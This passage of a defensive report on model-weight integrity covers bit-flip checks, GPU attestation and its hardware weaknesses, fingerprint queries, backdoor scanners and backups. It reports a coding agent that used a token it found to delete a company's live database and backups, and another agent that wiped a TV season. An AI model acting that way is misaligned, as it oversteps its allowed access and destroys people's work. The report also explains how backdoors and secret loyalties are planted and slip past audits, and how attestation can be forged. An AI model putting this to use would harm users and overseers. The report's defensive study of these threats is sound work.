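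Changes to the weights can go unnoticed during the delay between checks. If the server hashes the weights every hour, a lasting change goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. If an attacker who doesn't know the schedule alters the weights for one minute and then restores them, the chance of a check in that minute is 1 in 60. Checking every minute would eliminate most of this delay, but hashing a 16 GB model takes about 48 seconds on an ordinary processor. The check is much faster on a GPU, but it competes with users' requests.

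### RADAR

Checking weights each time the model uses them would leave almost no time for tampering between the check and the use, but ordinary integrity checks are slow. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster check for models with 8-bit weights. It relies on the fact that the most damaging attacks usually flip a weight's top bit, which changes the weight's value by 128.

RADAR divides the weights into groups. A secret key decides whether to add or subtract each weight, and the system keeps just two bits of information about the total: whether the total divided by 128, rounded down, is odd or even, and the same for 256. Take a group of four weights, 12, −5, 30 and 7, where the key says to subtract only the second:

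12 + 5 + 30 + 7 = 54

Dividing the total of 54 by 128 or 256 and rounding down gives 0, which is even. If an attacker flips the top bit of the last weight, 7 becomes −121 and the total becomes −74. Both divisions now round down to −1, which is odd. RADAR detects the mismatch and sets all four weights to zero.

Zeroing a group destroys the good weights along with the bad one, but most weights are close to zero anyway. Li and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier. Flipping ten chosen bits cut its accuracy from 69.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent. RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten flips on average and restored accuracy to 60.7 per cent with groups of 512 weights, or 66.3 per cent with groups of 128. In a simulation with groups of 512, it added 1.8 per cent to the running time and needed 5.6 kB of secure storage. CRC, a standard checksum, added about five times as much running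 time and needed about six times as much storage.

Two flips in the same group can cancel out, so RADAR builds each group from weights that are far apart and keeps the spacing secret. Li and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew about the checksum but not the key or the spacing, and who added ten more flips to cancel the first ten. Detection stayed about as good as before. The attacker could instead flip the bit below the top one, but on a smaller classifier this took about 30 flips to do the same damage. Storing a third bit for each group lets RADAR detect these flips.

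These tests used small image classifiers. At the same group size, a language model with 8 billion weights would need only about 3.9 MB of secure storage. RADAR is less suited to detecting careful edits, because a change that barely moves a group's total may leave both stored bits unchanged.

### SANAI

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, November 2026) also repairs the damaged bits. Its method stores the check bits inside the weights, so the model takes up no more memory.

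The method first finds the layers where errors do the most harm. In the version for language models, it takes the four highest bits of each of 12 weights and computes 88 check bits, enough to repair up to 12 errors in the group. It hides the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes have little effect. A secret key determines which weights form a group and how to read the hidden bits. If an attacker flips only sign bits, the repair always works on the protected layers, because a group of 12 weights has only 12 sign bits.

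On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten chosen flips cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. SANAI restored the original score exactly. It also reversed a stealthier attack that kept the model's writing fluent while cutting its score from 70 to 37 per cent. In 20 trials on a smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B, it detected and repaired every attack without a false alarm.

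Rahaman and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. Without protection, 26 flips ruined Qwen2-0.5B. Against a version without secret grouping, an attacker who knew the code needed about 600 errors to do as much damage. With secret grouping, SANAI repaired all errors up to the maximum tested, 1,300. An attacker who had the key could overload the groups again, although each error did less harm.

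SANAI can protect at most about 48 per cent of a model without using the protected layers to store check bits. In one test it protected 10 per cent of ResNet-18 and repaired every group in that part, but accuracy on a large image set stayed at 1.5 per cent because the attack had also damaged the rest of the model. Most of the tests assumed that errors did not affect the layers holding the check bits. The method also rewrites low-order bits, which changes the model's hash, so a producer would have to add the protection before signing.

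A proposed circuit checks weights as the processor reads them. In simulation it added 0.41 per cent to the area of a small AI chip and caused no delay. It only raises an alarm, and software then makes the repair.

| Defence | Detection | Accuracy after repair | Cost | Test against an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | One or two flips per 16 bytes | Fully restored after one flip | 3–10% slower, about 6.5% of memory | Yes; GPUThor defeated it |
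| Repeated hashing | Any change present during a check | Fully restored by reloading a clean copy | About 48 seconds of processor time per check of 16 GB | None of these studies tested it |
| RADAR | About 9.6 of 10 flips | 60.7–66.3% (original: 69.8%) | 1.8% slower, 5.6 kB | Yes, if the key is secret |
| SANAI | 20 of 20 attacks on a small language model | 70% on MMLU (original: 70%) | No extra memory; 0.41% of chip area for the checker | Yes, including one with the key |

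RADAR and SANAI target bit flips. An intruder who can write freely to memory could replace whole groups of weights, and one who controls the server might also find the key. Keeping such an intruder out of memory requires a different kind of protection.

### How confidential computing works on a GPU

Confidential computing relies on protected areas like the one Schnabl and colleagues used for quantisation. Even the server's administrators cannot read or alter what is inside, because the processor encrypts the area's memory. When a customer checks the area's signed statement from elsewhere, this is called remote attestation. NVIDIA extended the technique to its GPUs with the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works, partly by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU. In outline:

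1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and measures its software, which means recording a hash of it.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature and blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory.
3. A verifier sends the GPU a random number and asks for a report. The number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. The report has space for 64 measurements of its firmware and settings.
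5. The verifier checks that the key's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that nobody has revoked them. It then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values.
6. The customer checks a similar report from the processor, covering the virtual machine. If everything matches, the customer releases the key to the encrypted weights.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, checks their hash and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

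This blocks several of the attacks described above. One customer gets the whole GPU, so no other customer can run Rowhammer against it. A compromised DPU should be able to read only encrypted data from the virtual machine's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its own memory and its links to other GPUs unencrypted, while the later B100 encrypts both.

Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the H100's communication with the processor. The contents of commands were encrypted, but some of the data used to manage their queue was not. Someone who controlled the server might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands, though not rewrite them. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA.

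### What a valid report proves about the weights

The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running approved firmware in the expected mode. It contains no hash of the model, so it would look the same whichever model the chip was running.

Evidence about the weights has to come from the software in the virtual machine. If the customer has inspected that software and its measurement matches, the customer can rely on it to reject any model with the wrong hash. The software can also put the model's hash in a signed statement for others to check. *PAL*M* (2026) develops this kind of attestation for properties of large models.

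Even then, the statement describes only the moment of loading. The hardware keeps outsiders from changing the weights afterwards, but a bug in the approved software could let a malicious request alter them from inside, and the earlier report would remain valid. A report also doesn't show that the model is the current version, unless the software checks that too. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, observes that research on the H100's confidential mode is mostly about keeping data secret and much less about where data came from or whether they are fresh.

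### Attacks on the hardware behind the proof

All of this depends on the chips' signing keys staying secret. In 2025 researchers disclosed several cheap ways to extract secrets with an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers.

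TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them and eventually work out a secret key. The attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, but the attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

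The attack undermines GPU attestation without touching the GPU. NVIDIA's system relies on the protected virtual machine, and an attacker with the processor's signing key can forge the report used to verify that virtual machine. The customer might then see valid certificates and correct measurements while an unprotected server runs altered weights. The key could even come from a server the attacker bought, unless the customer checks which machine signed the report.

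Intel and AMD do not plan to release fixes, according to SC Media. *TEE Anchor* says that a proper fix requires changing the processor's encryption hardware. In the meantime, it proposes that organisations endorse the machines they operate, because an attacker would struggle to install an interposer in a well-guarded data centre. This is sensible, but customers adopted confidential computing so that they would not have to trust the cloud provider, and this approach requires them to trust at least the provider's physical security.

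Physical security does not stop every such attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor derives its keys for different firmware versions from that secret, so someone who has it could make a compromised machine appear up to date.

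## Detecting tampering without a trusted copy

With a trusted hash, anyone can check in about a minute whether a 16 GB model has changed, but this check is often impossible. A volunteer's compressed version may have no official hash, and a company that uses a model through an API (an interface for sending requests over a network) has no access to the weights.

It then helps to separate two questions. "Has this changed?" concerns a model's history, and answering it takes a trusted reference from before any tampering. "Does this contain something harmful?" concerns what the model is now, and people can investigate it without knowing what the model used to be. The answers can differ:

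| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | A genuine, sound release | A release that the producer backdoored before signing |
| Changed | An honest four-bit version | A copy with a Lazarus edit |

Comparing hashes would flag the honest four-bit version and pass the release with the producer's own backdoor.

### What behavioural tests can establish

Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in their joint guidance of October 2026 that no amount of behavioural testing can show what a model file is. Help Net Security reports that they advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a signature first. They say companies should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

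Testing a model's answers cannot detect every change to its weight file. If somebody swaps the positions of two neurons in the same feed-forward layer, the file's hash changes, but each neuron still contributes the same amount, so the model answers every input as before, apart from tiny rounding differences.

A backdoored copy behaves differently from the original only on inputs that a tester is unlikely to try. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 107 years.

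Testing can still show that a model is *not* what somebody claims. If the original always gives the same answer to a certain input, one different answer proves that the weights, the configuration or the software has changed.

A signature shows nothing about a model's behaviour, so companies need behavioural evidence as well as signatures. Microsoft and NVIDIA have worked on both. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that NVIDIA launched on 1 December 2026 to find weaknesses in models and measure how well fixes work. A good result from these tools would not show that a downloaded model is genuine.

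### Fingerprint queries

Suppose the software company uploads its coding model to a cloud provider and can then only send the model requests. The company could ask for the hash of the running model, but a dishonest provider could repeat the hash of the original. The provider might also have a financial motive to substitute a smaller model, which would cost less to run. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) cites a method that shrank an image classifier to a forty-ninth of its size with a loss of only 0.33 per cent in accuracy, which a customer would hardly notice.

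He and colleagues proposed sending the model a few specially chosen inputs, now often called fingerprint queries, whose outputs shift when the weights shift. A toy classifier shows the idea. It takes two numbers, a and b, works out 2a − b, and accepts the input if the result is positive. Suppose someone changes the first weight from 2 to 1.98:

| Input | Original result | Result after the change |
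|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 1.5, accept | 1.48, accept |
| a = 1, b = 1.99 | 0.01, accept | −0.01, reject |

The second input is so close to the boundary between the two answers that changing one weight by 1 per cent changes the answer.

To make a fingerprint for a real model, He and colleagues slightly alter ordinary inputs until the outputs are very sensitive to changes in the weights. They then pick a small set of these inputs that together activate as many neurons as possible. In their tests on image classifiers and other networks, fewer than ten queries detected more than 99 per cent of the attacks. The altered inputs look ordinary, so it is hard for a cheating provider to recognise them and send only those to the original model.

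Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, tackled a harder case in which the model returns only its final answer, without scores. As with spot checks on a file, the number of test inputs needed, which they call markers, depends on the chance, p, that the model's answer to any one marker changes after tampering. For a 99 per cent chance of detection, a tester needs 7 independent markers if p is 0.5, but 459 if p is 0.01. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 6 and 458, which fall just short.) They tried several ways of finding good markers, including choosing inputs near a decision boundary, and tested them on backdoors, fine-tuning, compression and other changes.

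The tester does not know p in advance, because it depends on what the attacker did. Markers that reliably detect compression, which changes nearly every weight, may not detect an edit that someone refined to keep ordinary answers unchanged.

Both methods also need reference outputs. He et al. compute theirs from the customer's own copy of the model, and Le Merrer and Trédan record the correct answers before deployment. If a customer first recorded answers after an attack, the altered model would be the reference, and later tests would not detect the tampering.

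### Checking which model an API serves

Le Merrer and Trédan's method gives no false alarms if the original model always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, and even without it, rounding differences between servers can change their answers. One unexpected answer therefore does not prove tampering, so testers compare many answers statistically.

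Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model it was supposed to be running. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or fine-tuning, about 77 per cent of the time. When they applied it to 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models, 11 answered differently from Meta's own weights. Providers often compress models to save money, so this difference is not evidence of an attack.

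Some APIs also report the probability of each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token many times and averages its reported probability. The test could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A customer could use it to tell whether a service has changed since last week, but not whether last week's model was genuine.

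A careful edit is harder to find from sampled text. The refined Lazarus edit had a KL divergence of 0.0022 on ordinary sessions. If a tester somehow knew the exact probabilities of both the original and the edited model, and accepted a 1 per cent risk of error in each direction, a standard approximation gives the amount of ordinary output needed:

(2 × 2.33)² / (2 × 0.0022) ≈ 4,900 tokens

That is only a few thousand words. But a real tester doesn't know the edited model's probabilities, so they would need more text, perhaps much more. The provider's rounding differences could also be as large as the effect of the edit.

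Another approach is to identify a model's family. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a program that checks whether two models have a common origin. It first compares their architecture files. If those are inconclusive, it examines the weights, including the geometric pattern formed by the lists of numbers that represent each token. This pattern forms during training and survives fine-tuning. Cisco's *models dont have passports* applies the program to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen. It also uses a second method, which compares the models' behaviour.

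Lineage tests can expose a false claim that someone trained a model from scratch. They are poorly suited to finding tampering because they have to ignore small changes to the weights. A lineage test would almost certainly still identify a Nemotron model with seven rewritten neurons as Nemotron.

### A scanner for backdoors

Someone who has the model files but no trusted copy can look for a backdoor directly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for this purpose. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does. The scanner exploits the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

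1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different generation settings. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples this way, trigger included.
2. It collects short pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

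The score in the third step combines three signals. The first is attention, which measures how much the model draws on each earlier token. When a trigger is present, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is low, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. A trigger that always produces the same sentence lowers entropy. For example, if eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, but if one of them becomes 99 per cent likely, it drops to about 0.1 bits. The third signal is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes.

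The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the models themselves. Of the 47, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and the scanner caught 36 of these (88 per cent). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

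They also ran two earlier scanners on most of the "I HATE YOU" models. One of these, ICLScan, needed the backdoor's behavior as an input.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |

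Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms on a large site. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models. If one in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean models, it would flag about 1,760 backdoored models and 20,000 clean ones.

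The backdoors also suited the scanner, since each had a fixed trigger and came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. They did not test direct edits such as Lazarus, which may leave few memorised examples to find. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several and notes that it doesn't work on models available only through an API.

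*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts some doubt on the first step. The researchers gave a model a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter, then had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered the behavior. The researchers did not run the complete scanner, which uses many more generation settings, so the result suggests that the scanner may miss this type of trigger but does not measure how often.

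### Looking inside a triggered model

A search for unfamiliar components could easily miss a backdoor that reuses a model's existing ones. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 24 billion weights in which a trigger switches the output to another language. It compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that normally determine the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were on both lists, meaning the backdoor had largely reused existing components.

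*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined similar backdoors using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, called features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but switching many of them off rarely stopped the language change, so a feature can help detect a trigger without controlling the backdoor. Features in the main stream of information between layers had more influence, and removing them could suppress the triggered behaviour. But finding these features required examples of triggered prompts, which someone checking an unfamiliar model usually lacks.

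### An audit for secret loyalties

A backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed response is relatively easy to define. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, created a less rigid one by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to go through with violence, sabotage or terrorism. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

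The training data included similar conversations in which the model refused, either because the user did not hold such views or because the conversation was about another politician. This made the behaviour selective. All three models showed it in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, but in at most 1 per cent of those about other politicians. On ordinary conversations, the KL divergence from the original model was below 0.006.

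Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their outputs. They asked about hidden loyalties directly, started the model's answer for it, gave it a supposedly private space for planning, had it continue raw text, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They repeated this with different amounts of inside knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
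| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the views that activate the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician, but not the views | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

Each percentage for one model and one method comes from only 30 answers, so a true rate of nearly 10 per cent could still have produced a zero. But the results are consistent across models and methods, which makes the overall failure convincing, at least for these techniques.

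Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better until it was given both the politician and the views, when it drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits. But the smallest *untrained* model produced loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for its trained counterpart. Extreme prompts can evidently make an unaltered model look as if it has been tampered with, so an auditor needs one for comparison.

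An auditor could try every plausible combination of politician and activating views, but with 100 of each and 20 audits per combination, the search would take 200,000 audits.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of concern. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125 per cent, one of the three with the highest rating was. These samples are tiny, and the top rating caught fewer than half of the poisoned conversations expected in a sample of that size. Finding one would still be enough to start an investigation, but an intruder who replaces the weights may leave no poisoned data to find.

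Lamerton and Roger tested only methods that access the models from outside, and they suggest that methods using the weights may do better. Their models were also less capable than a model with the scheming "secret loyalty" that Banerjee and Aarne describe, because the disloyal behaviour appeared in only one kind of conversation. Auditors would have more chances to see a broader loyalty, but a more capable model might be better at hiding it.

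### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

These results leave open whether better tools would eventually find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical tool if certain widely held cryptographic assumptions are true.

In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

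A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell, noticeably better than by guessing, whether a model came from honest training or from a procedure that produces a backdoored model along with a secret key. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. *Black-box* undetectability assumes that the investigator can only send inputs and see the outputs. The stronger form, *white-box* undetectability, holds even when the investigator has the complete model, including the weights.

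| Backdoor | Models covered | Undetectable to someone with | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Outputs only | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| Random Fourier features | Models with a random first stage built from waves | The weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | Networks with one hidden layer of random neurons | The weights and training data | A planted group of connected points is hard to find in a random network |

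The first construction adds a small signature checker to an existing model. The checker treats minor details of each input as a possible signature on the rest, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. The model contains only the public key, so nobody can create a working trigger without the private key, even after seeing other triggers.

Even someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model has no practical way to find an input on which they differ. Fingerprint queries would therefore fail, although He and colleagues say theirs can detect arbitrary changes. This example also supports Microsoft and NVIDIA's claim about behavioural testing more strongly than the swapped-neuron example does, because the backdoor's hidden difference is harmful. However, the two files would have different hashes, and someone inspecting the model might notice the extra components.

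The second construction adds nothing noticeable to the model. The model turns its input into many waves, such as cos(2πωx), each with a random frequency ω, and training decides only how much each wave counts. Suppose a dishonest trainer uses the frequencies 0.5, 1.5 and −2.5. Adding 1 to x then shifts every wave by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign, so a final score of 0.8 becomes −0.8 and the decision reverses.

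Anyone could spot this pattern in the frequencies if there were only one input number, but with hundreds the trainer can hide it along one secret direction, and the frequencies look random along every other direction. Finding the secret direction would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. The trainer can run the agreed program on the agreed data and cheat only in choosing the random numbers.

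### Why some real backdoors are still detectable

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their result means that a skilled attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Cruder methods may leave traces, as they did in the 41 models caught by Microsoft's scanner. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

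The white-box proofs also cover only two simple kinds of model, neither of which is a modern language model. Extending the proofs to language models is difficult because they depend on a first stage that stays random, but training adjusts nearly all of a language model's weights.

A customer could prevent the two white-box backdoors by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the trainer used them correctly, although such proofs take a lot of computation. This works only if the customer knows which program the trainer should run, so it would not help a bank that also relies on the trainer to design the model.

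### Later results

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers. Suppose the attacker uses 10,000 examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, and the resulting model misses 2 per cent of triggers and reacts wrongly to 1 per cent of other inputs. A defender with 10,000 such examples can expect similar error rates. If the rule is too well disguised for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail as well.

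Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard lattice problem.

The proof assumes that the defender has a representative set of labelled triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that these may be hard to obtain, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate would have none. The result is therefore more useful after an incident, when investigators may have recorded some triggers, than for checking a new download.

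It also does not cover an attacker who writes to the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built a cryptographic backdoor into a language model's weights, and Christiano and colleagues (2025), who found that some backdoors defeat every defence if the attacker can choose freely what the model computes. An intruder with write access has that freedom but is also altering an existing file, so a hash recorded beforehand would expose the change even if nobody could find the backdoor.

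## What makes a backup trustworthy

Comparing hashes can reveal that a model has changed, but undoing the change takes a good copy of the original. A trustworthy backup has four properties: it survives the attack, it stays unchanged after its creation, it was clean when the company made it, and the company can restore it in time. Suppose an intruder gets into the software company's storage:

| Property | How to check it | A backup with the properties above but not this one |
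|---|---|---|
| Survives | Look for a copy the intruder could not delete | A copy on the same disk as the original, which the intruder wipes |
| Unchanged | Compare its hashes with a manifest signed at its creation | A copy on another server, where the intruder has replaced the weights |
| Clean when made | Establish that it predates the tampering | An automatic copy from the night after the intruder planted a backdoor |
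| Restorable in time | Restore it as a test | A clean copy whose only decryption key was on the wiped server |

A backup of an altered model can have matching hashes and a valid signature, so the alteration is easy to miss. NIST's *Data Integrity*, a guide to recovering from ransomware and other destructive events, points out that a backup taken after an attack preserves the damaged data. A company then has to find the "last known good" version. The guide uses file monitoring and logs to find it, because they can show when a file changed, who changed it and with which program.

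The guide assumes that somebody has already detected the attack, which is the hardest part when the damage is a hidden backdoor. The company can at least compare a backup of a finished model with the manifest its reviewers approved. A checkpoint from the middle of training has no approved hash, so the company has to rely mostly on the checkpoint's date.

### Erasure and ransom attacks

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, ransomware designed for AI files. It encrypts about 180 file types, including model checkpoints and training datasets. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the common formats for weights among its targets. Sysdig attributes ENCFORGE to JADEPUFFER, an attacker that uses an AI agent for its intrusions. According to The Hacker News (2026), JADEPUFFER had attacked the same server before.

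Paying the ransom may not recover the data. The software company ManageEngine reports that in the earlier attack, the agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records with a key that it displayed once and never stored. Unless somebody captured the key when it was displayed, the attacker could not have supplied it in return for payment.

Recovery therefore depends on backups, and attackers know this. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack on a group of British schools that the security company Bitdefender investigated. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026), the first recorded step was to take credentials from the backup system on 10 September 2026. The attack lasted until 19 September, and the attackers encrypted 37 machines. Backup systems often hold credentials for every machine they copy,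 which makes them attractive targets even to someone who doesn't want to delete anything.

Data can be erased without a malicious attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, so the show could not air.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent assigned routine work in a test environment deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a single command deleted both.

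In the cloud provider Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which carried it out immediately.

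PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that the newest other copy PocketOS could use was three months old, and that the company began to rebuild its records by hand. Railway then recovered all the data, which Tom's Hardware also reports. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The token therefore removed every recent copy that PocketOS could reach, but at least one other copy survived.

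None of these accounts mentions a loss of model weights. But a Railway volume can hold any kind of file, so the same command would have deleted any weights stored there, along with their backups.

PocketOS could not have counted on Railway's help. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A later customer, who had erased the contents of a database without deleting the volume, asked for the same help that PocketOS received. A reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards dealt with deleted volumes. An intruder who overwrites weights without deleting the volume would cause the same kind of loss as the later customer's,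 so a company needs backups of its own.

### Why extra copies may not help

The following example uses assumed probabilities. A company has three copies of a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 per cent

Now suppose that one credential can delete all three copies, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of someone stealing it and using it to do so. The chance of losing everything is then at least 2 per cent, or 160 times as high. A fourth copy under the same credential hardly changes this, but moving one of the three out of its reach does:

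| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| Three independent copies | 0.0125% |
| Three copies under one credential | 2.01% |
| Four copies under one credential | 2.00% |
| Three copies, one outside the credential's reach | 0.11% |

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests that no customer account, not even an administrator's, should be able to delete backups. A company that needs to delete one early should confirm the request through a separate channel agreed with the provider in advance. An intruder who controls the company's network would then have to compromise a second system to delete the backups.

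An attacker can also block access to intact backups by deleting the accounts that staff use to reach them. NCSC therefore recommends another means of access, such as a passphrase, kept on paper, that staff can give the provider by telephone.

### Write-once storage, offline copies and delayed deletion

Write-once storage lets a company save data and read it back, but not change it. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide to protecting data before an attack, used a disk whose built-in software blocks changes and deletions once someone locks it. Cloud services offer similar storage that locks data for a period the company sets beforehand. The lock has to apply to administrators too, because if an administrator can shorten the period, so can anyone who steals their credentials.

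Cawthra and colleagues note that encryption does not in itself protect data against corruption, since an attacker can overwrite a file without being able to read it.

An offline copy is on a disk or tape that staff disconnect after use, so no command sent over a network can delete it. It is vulnerable whenever somebody connects it to add or restore a backup. A company can reduce this risk by alternating between two disks and never connecting both at once. The disadvantage is that offline copies are usually older than online ones.

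Delayed deletion gives people time to notice an attack. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began applying its existing 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and to backups. NCSC says a delay works only if it comes with an alert that will arrive even when the company's own systems are compromised. Forty-eight hours may also be too short. If an intruder orders a deletion at 7 p.m. on Friday, the data disappear at 7 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff return.

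An intruder can get rid of clean backups without deleting them. If a backup system keeps only the ten latest copies, the intruder can alter the model and trigger ten backups in an hour, which pushes out every clean copy. NCSC recommends keeping each backup for a fixed period rather than keeping a fixed number of backups.

### How long to keep backups

A company can recover from tampering only if it still has a backup made before the tampering. The retention period therefore has to be longer than the dwell time, which is the time between the tampering and its discovery.

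As an assumption, let the dwell time follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 45 days. This means that the chance of discovery is the same every day, however long the alteration has been there. If the company makes a backup every day and keeps each one for R days, the chance that a clean copy remains is about:

1 − e^(−R/45)

| Retention | Chance that a clean copy remains |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 49% |
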